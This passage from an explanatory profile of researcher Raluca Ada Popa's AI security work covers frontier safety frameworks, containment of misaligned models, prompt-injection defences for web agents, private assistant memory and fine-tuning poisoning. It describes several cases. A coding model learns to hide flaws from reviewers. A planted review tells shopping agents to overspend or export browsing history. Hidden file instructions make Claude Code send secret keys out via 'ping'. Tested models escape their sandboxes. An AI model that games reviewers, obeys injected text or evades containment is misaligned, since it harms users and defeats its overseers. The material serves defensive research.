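The grid model would probably reach the cyber level. The company would then have to write a safety case, and an internal governance body would have to accept the remaining risk before any outside release. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google DeepMind recognises that states might want such a model, but argues that automated cyber defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. It may apply more security than the framework recommends, but the recommendation accepts a considerable risk for the sake of faster development, because it leaves a model that could help black out a city without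 protection designed to stop a hostile government.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed these levels and the 2+ standard, but called the governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair because the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

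### Two defences against a misaligned model

Shah and colleagues want developers to address misalignment by training the model to pursue the right goals and by limiting the damage it can do if that training fails.

Training can fail because the developer rewards the wrong thing, or because the model learns an unintended goal that fits the rewards it received. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever it adopts the model's changes. The model may learn to get changes adopted instead of writing good code, and hide flaws where reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

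Better supervision would help, but people may struggle to judge work beyond their own abilities. The authors suggest having AI systems point out flaws in each other's work. A lawyer might need weeks to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few suspicious lines picked out by a second system. Experiments with this kind of debate have had mixed results. In one, training models to debate improved the accuracy of AI judges by about 4%. Researchers also have no fully realistic way to test how well people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

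Limiting the damage relies on computer security. The authors propose treating the model as an "untrusted insider", much as a company limits what an employee can do without assuming that the employee is dishonest. The model gets its own identity and permissions, works in an isolated environment and can reach only what its task requires. The company logs its actions, and other systems monitor it for unusual behaviour. Developers can often restrict an AI system more tightly than a person. A coding agent, for example, may need only read access to most of the internet and permission to send data to a few sites.

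Popa's earlier systems were also designed on the assumption that a component might be hostile. CryptDB uses encryption to keep data from the database administrator, and Opaque uses it to keep data from the cloud's operating system. An AI agent usually has to read the data it works on, so the defences in the AGI paper depend more on limiting what the agent can do with that data. These defences also help if an outsider takes control of a well-behaved model.

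The authors call their thinking on this "particularly tentative". Ordinary isolation software is large and always has flaws, and they expect that AI systems may eventually escape it. They recommend reducing the amount of code that has to be trusted and proving mathematically that the trusted code that remains is correct. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gained access to outside systems.

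Even perfect containment would not remove the need for good training. The authors hope that aligned models will help align their successors, and a model held back only by restrictions might do alignment research badly in ways that are hard to detect.

Safety cases for misalignment follow the same pattern as those for misuse. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause severe harm, or that people would notice a harmful action and stop it in time. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that the first argument might soon stop applying.

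### Reception and objections

Clark (2025) praised Google DeepMind in *Import AI 407* for its honesty about misalignment and wondered why such worrying statements from AI companies did not attract more attention. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, who called the work an "admirable effort" but said that "much more is needed".

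Fortune also reported that the paper criticised Anthropic for paying too little attention to security and OpenAI for focusing too much on alignment research. The paper's wording is milder. It puts more emphasis than Anthropic does on robust training, monitoring and security. It differs from OpenAI on automating alignment research, which it treats as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main goal.

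The definition of AGI leaves room for argument about which tasks count and how to compare a machine with skilled adults, so AGI may be too vague a target for a safety plan. This is a limited problem for the misuse strategy, because its safeguards depend on specific capabilities, and a model could help attack a power grid long before anyone agreed to call it AGI. But the capability thresholds are vague too. The authors ask what it would mean for a model to "meaningfully" increase an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, and under the framework, Google DeepMind answers such questions for its own models.

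A more serious objection is that companies already know many useful precautions, and what matters is whether their leaders will pay for them. A detailed plan helps somewhat because staff and outsiders can see what a company has left undone, and cheaper safeguards are easier to approve. Shah and colleagues also write that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Still, the critics are largely right, because neither document gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release, and the framework repeatedly cites harm to innovation as a reason for weaker security.

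A company may gain only limited time by guarding its weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trailed the leading ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. By that estimate, a criminal group that could not steal the grid model might be able to download something similar about half a year later.

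Half a year still helps if grid operators use it to repair their software. CodeMender's first 72 fixes took about that long, including the time to build the tool, which suggests that defenders would need to work much faster to protect a whole national grid. Securing model weights also keeps attackers away from a company's unreleased models and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. These benefits remain even if open-weight models catch up with the company's public models.

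Google DeepMind concedes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field follows them. The framework allows weaker security for a model if it is no more capable than public models with less protection. This makes sense for a single release, since protecting capabilities that people can get elsewhere achieves little. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for all.

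## Protecting AI agents and language models, 2024 to 2026

A year before the AGI paper proposed treating a model as an untrusted insider, Popa was working on software based on a similar idea. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, buy things or edit files as well as answer questions. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Popa co-authored, describes such models as untrusted components because nobody can test in advance for everything they might do.

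In the GoEX paper's running example, a user asks an assistant to email the user's boss, and it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. The user could approve every action beforehand, but this takes up much of the time an agent is supposed to save, and people are bad at judging code by reading it. GoEX instead lets the agent act and has the user check the result. When possible, the user can undo an action, for example by having the software delete a Slack message the agent just sent, or restore an email from a copy made before it was deleted. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. A user might let the agent order a pizza, accepting that it could go to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account.

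Undoing an agent's actions works for honest mistakes that the user notices quickly. It does little against an attacker who tricks the agent into sending out private data, because the attacker keeps the copy. In her later work on agents, Popa therefore tries to prevent harmful actions.

### Fixing the program before reading the page

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Agents that browse the web are especially exposed because anyone can post a product review or a forum comment. Most of them run in a loop called ReAct, in which the model chooses one action based on the current page, the agent carries it out, and the loop repeats with the new page. The model therefore processes strangers' text when it chooses an action, often while the agent is logged in to the user's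 account.

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong default. Popa and the Berkeley security researcher David Wagner are among the eight authors. In an earlier version, they called compile-and-execute "plan-then-execute". Their example is a user who asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200.

A ReAct agent might handle the request like this:

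1. It opens the shop, searches for headphones and reads the results.
2. It opens several product pages, including one for a $2,000 pair. A review there tells AI agents to ignore the user's budget and buy this pair.
3. The model chooses its next action with the review in front of it, and may obey. A different review could tell it to open the settings page and export the user's browsing history.

A compile-and-execute agent does the planning first:

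1. The model receives the request and a description of the functions the shop offers, such as searching and adding to the cart. It has not seen any page.
2. It writes a short program that searches for noise-cancelling headphones, drops everything over $200, sorts the rest by rating and adds the first pair to the cart.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. No model reads the reviews, and the program contains no step that exports anything.

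Giving a ReAct agent the same list of functions would not be enough, because the model would still choose the next function after reading hostile text.

Some tasks require a model to read such text, for example to summarise reviews. The program can then call a separate model that has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed format. A planted instruction may make that value wrong and so send the program down a different branch, but only one that already exists. Piet and colleagues call this "outcome manipulation" and distinguish it from "control-flow hijacking", in which the attacker adds new actions.

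The distinction matters less when the attacker wants one of the permitted actions. In another of their examples, a program approves a software change if a model judges the code valid. An attacker who fools that model gets bad code approved without adding a step. The guarantee is most useful for tasks like shopping for headphones, where the worst permitted outcome is a bad product in the cart.

### How much of the web this covers

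Piet and colleagues tested the scope of their proposal on WebArena, a benchmark of 860 tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Without running an agent, six annotators judged whether someone could write the whole program for each task in advance, using only the user's request and a complete, trustworthy description of the site's functions. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, then all six reviewed the labels together until they agreed.

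They judged that 699 tasks (81%) needed no language model while the program ran. The other 161 needed one to interpret text, and none needed a new plan partway through. The share of tasks that needed a model varied a lot by site, and on Wikipedia it was 21 of 23.

This is good evidence that many routine web tasks don't need a ReAct loop, but weaker evidence about what people will ask of agents, because benchmark tasks tend to be well defined. An agent told to read someone's email and carry out every request in it, for example, can't plan all its steps before reading the email.

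The bigger gap is between the functions assumed and those that sites actually offer. WebArena's forum offers only 16 functions to outside programs, enough for 33% of its tasks. Developers can add functions that click through the site automatically, but they have to update these when the site changes. A model could write them instead, but if it explores the live site, a planted comment could lead it to write a review-reading function that secretly forwards data, and every later program would use that function.

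Chow, Zhu and colleagues, again including Popa and Wagner, built a working agent called Baya (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). They wrote the functions for four WebArena sites by hand. Baya's model writes a Python program and tests it against made-up responses, without internet access. A separate process then runs the program on the site. If the program fails, the model can revise it up to three times, but it receives only error messages with no page content.

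The table gives averages over three language models. The task completion figures cover 581 tasks on the four sites, and the attack tests cover two of those sites.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| ReAct with browser and the same functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
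| ReAct with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The attack figures count any step that an injection influenced. Injections often influenced the ReAct agents, but attackers reached their final goal in only one of the twelve combinations of ReAct agent, model and site, and there only 5.6% of the time. Baya's score of zero is still more reassuring than a low score from a ReAct agent, because it follows from the design and should hold against untried attacks. That score doesn't cover outcome manipulation, which Chow and colleagues left out of scope.

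Fixed programs also handle unexpected situations poorly. If a user mistypes "furniture" as "furnture", a program may search for the misspelled word and report that the shop has none, while a ReAct agent would probably notice the typo and search again. In the forum attack tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61% of the users' own tasks, compared with 92% for the ReAct agent with the same functions.

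Piet and colleagues accept that ReAct is better for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration and for tasks that span many sites. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends full advance plans for highly structured sites and step-by-step choices for dynamic ones. It classes dashboards such as GitLab's as dynamic, yet Baya matched or beat the ReAct agents on GitLab with all three models. Good descriptions of a site's functions may make a dynamic site predictable enough to plan for.

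### Outside limits or more robust models

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, also treats the model as untrusted. It mainly proposes separate software that checks every action against a security policy before the action happens. In one of its eleven case studies, instructions hidden in a file told the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out using "ping", a network command it could run without asking for approval. A strict policy on what data may leave the machine could have stopped this even if the model followed the hidden instructions.

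Such a checker lets an agent change its plans as it learns more, which a fixed program does not. But someone has to write the policy, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that turning a vague request into a precise and correct policy is an open problem. Piet and colleagues add that checkers pass unclear cases to people, who get used to clicking "approve". In their own design, the program largely serves as the policy, because only the actions it contains can happen.

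Other researchers rely more on training models to ignore instructions in untrusted text. This approach needs no list of functions and works on any site. Wagner and Julien Piet, the compile-and-execute paper's lead author, had worked on such a defence, StruQ. Training clearly helps, since no attack on the ReAct agents reached its final goal when they used Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, attackers who adapt to a trained defence have repeatedly got past it. A web agent also can't ignore what it reads, because it needs the page to choose its next step.

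Restrictions imposed from outside a model can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes one of the escapes disclosed in July 2026 to gaps in how the restrictions were built, such as a shared service that could make external connections on the models' behalf.

The case for limits outside the model is strongest where a single failure could do serious harm. An attacker who can post a thousand reviews is still likely to get past a model that resists 99% of injections. But robust models remain the main defence against outcome manipulation, where the program relies on a model's reading of hostile text. An agent that approves software changes would need both a robust model and outside limits.

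### Opal and private memory

An assistant that remembers its user's emails, meetings and messages for years builds up a detailed record of that person's life on a company's servers. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026, with Popa as last author) presents a memory system that hides this record from the company. The assistant's reasoning runs inside hardware enclaves. Enclave memory is too small and expensive to hold everyone's data, so the system keeps most of it encrypted on an ordinary disk.

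As in Popa's earlier systems, encryption alone would still let the company see which records the assistant fetches, and those records tend to resemble the user's question. Opal hides which records are fetched by using oblivious RAM, a storage method in which every request reads and rewrites the same number of encrypted blocks, whichever record the enclave is fetching. Records also move between requests, so repeating a question doesn't access the same locations. Doubling the data adds only a little work to each request.

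The difficulty is that good memory systems look things up in several rounds, and the number of rounds depends on the question. Any variation would give something away. Opal does the variable part inside the enclave, using a small index of people, dates, projects and types of source. Suppose the user asks what Alice said about the budget last Monday:

1. A language model in an enclave picks out "Alice" and the date.
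2. The index narrows the search to records that match both.
3. The enclave estimates which of these are closest in meaning to the question, using compressed summaries that it holds in memory.
4. It fetches 200 detailed entries from the disk, picks the best ten, and fetches the text of those ten.
5. The model writes the answer.

The disk's operator sees fetches of the same size for every question. Opal deletes old records and reorganises its index when working on blocks that ordinary requests have already brought into the enclave, so this maintenance causes no extra traffic.

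Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal on a simulated year of one person's data, about 190,000 items, because real data of this kind is too sensitive to share. Opal retrieved text containing the right answer for 60.5% of questions, as graded by an AI model. This was 13 percentage points better than searching by meaning alone, and slightly better than Graphiti, an unprotected memory system, at 56.9%. In a three-year simulation, Opal scored 50.6%, about seven points below a version that never deleted anything.

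Opal's computing and storage would cost an estimated $1.40 million a year for a million users, or $1.40 per user. Including the cost of running the models raises this to $5.21 per user. The secure alternative used for comparison loads a user's whole encrypted database into the enclave for every question, and would cost $21.13 million a year before model costs. That design is wasteful, so the 15-fold saving does not show how much privacy adds to the cost of an ordinary service. A more useful comparison is response time, which was 2.32 seconds per question for Opal and 1.48 seconds for the same system without protected storage.

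Opal assumes that nobody has broken the enclave, so its guarantee doesn't cover the physical attacks of autumn 2025. Its threat model focuses on the company that runs the machines, so a prompt injection in a stored email could still reach the model that writes the answer.

### GradShield and fine-tuning

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but many also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. A few bad examples can undo the safety training, and some of them look harmless. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Popa and Wagner co-authored, proposes filtering out examples based on their effect on the model rather than their content.

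The method relies on how models begin their answers. Asked for something harmful, a safe model tends to start with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and a compromised one with "Sure". The safety measure S is the model's raw score for "I" minus its raw score for "Sure" on a harmful test question. The harmfulness score of a training example x is then

g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

L(x) is the error that training is meant to reduce, and g is the adjustment that the training algorithm makes to the gradient of L. ∇S is the direction in which moving the model's weights would make the model safer. Training moves the weights against g(∇L(x)), so a high positive score means that learning from x pushes the model away from safety. The score approximates the effect of retraining the model without each example in turn, but it needs only a single pass over the data, which takes about as long as one round of fine-tuning.

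GradShield first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests whether it is still safe. If it is, the process ends. Otherwise, GradShield scores the examples. If the scores form two clusters, it sets the threshold to separate them, and if not, it removes examples with unusually high scores. It then retrains and tests again. It lowers the threshold if the model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has become worse at the customer's task. If no threshold works, it rejects the request.

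The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

| Harmful examples | No defence | GradShield | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to harmful questions | 98% | 1% | 7% (Llama Guard, a content filter) |
| Harmless-looking examples that change the assistant's identity | 75% | 1% | 8% (SafeInstr, which adds safety examples) |
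| Milder toxic conversations | 16% | 6% | 0% (SafeInstr) |

GradShield's result in the second row is the most impressive, because Llama Guard still left a 53% success rate there. In the third row, two other methods did better than GradShield, so the abstract's claim that it "outperforms all baseline methods" is too strong. But GradShield was the only method that did well on all three kinds of data. SafeInstr, for example, left a 93% success rate on the first. GradShield also maintained performance on the summarising task throughout.

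When 90% of the examples were harmful, the success rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering. GradShield also assumes that the provider's safety test is reliable, so it does not cover hidden triggers and coded messages designed to pass that test. It works only when a provider controls the fine-tuning, and therefore not for open-weight models.

Popa also worked on the secrecy of models' reasoning. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that hiding a model's reasoning at the interface does not reliably keep it secret.

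### Her own public statements

Popa wrote nearly all her publications on AI security with co-authors, and she has made few individual statements. On 29 April 2025 she spoke on the Cryptographers' Panel at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco (RSAC, *The Cryptographers' Panel*, 2025). RSAC's questions for the panel included "What will security mean in a world that depends on AI?" ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two* cited her in covering a different subject, the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. The panellists thought that this threat was probably more than a decade away, but that hostile states were already acting on it.

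Popa had commercial interests in AI security at the time. *Insights from RSAC2025 Cryptographers Panel* (Bhasker, 2025) listed her posts at Berkeley and Google, and she had also co-founded Opaque Systems. The CodeMender announcement of October 2025 and her May 2026 talk on Gemini both concerned Google products. Her university research also had industry funding. Piet et al. and Hu et al. both listed Google and OpenAI among their funders.

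Popa appears to have said little publicly as an individual about when AGI might arrive, catastrophic risk or regulation. The 2025 AGI paper gives only a joint position on AGI timing and catastrophic risk.
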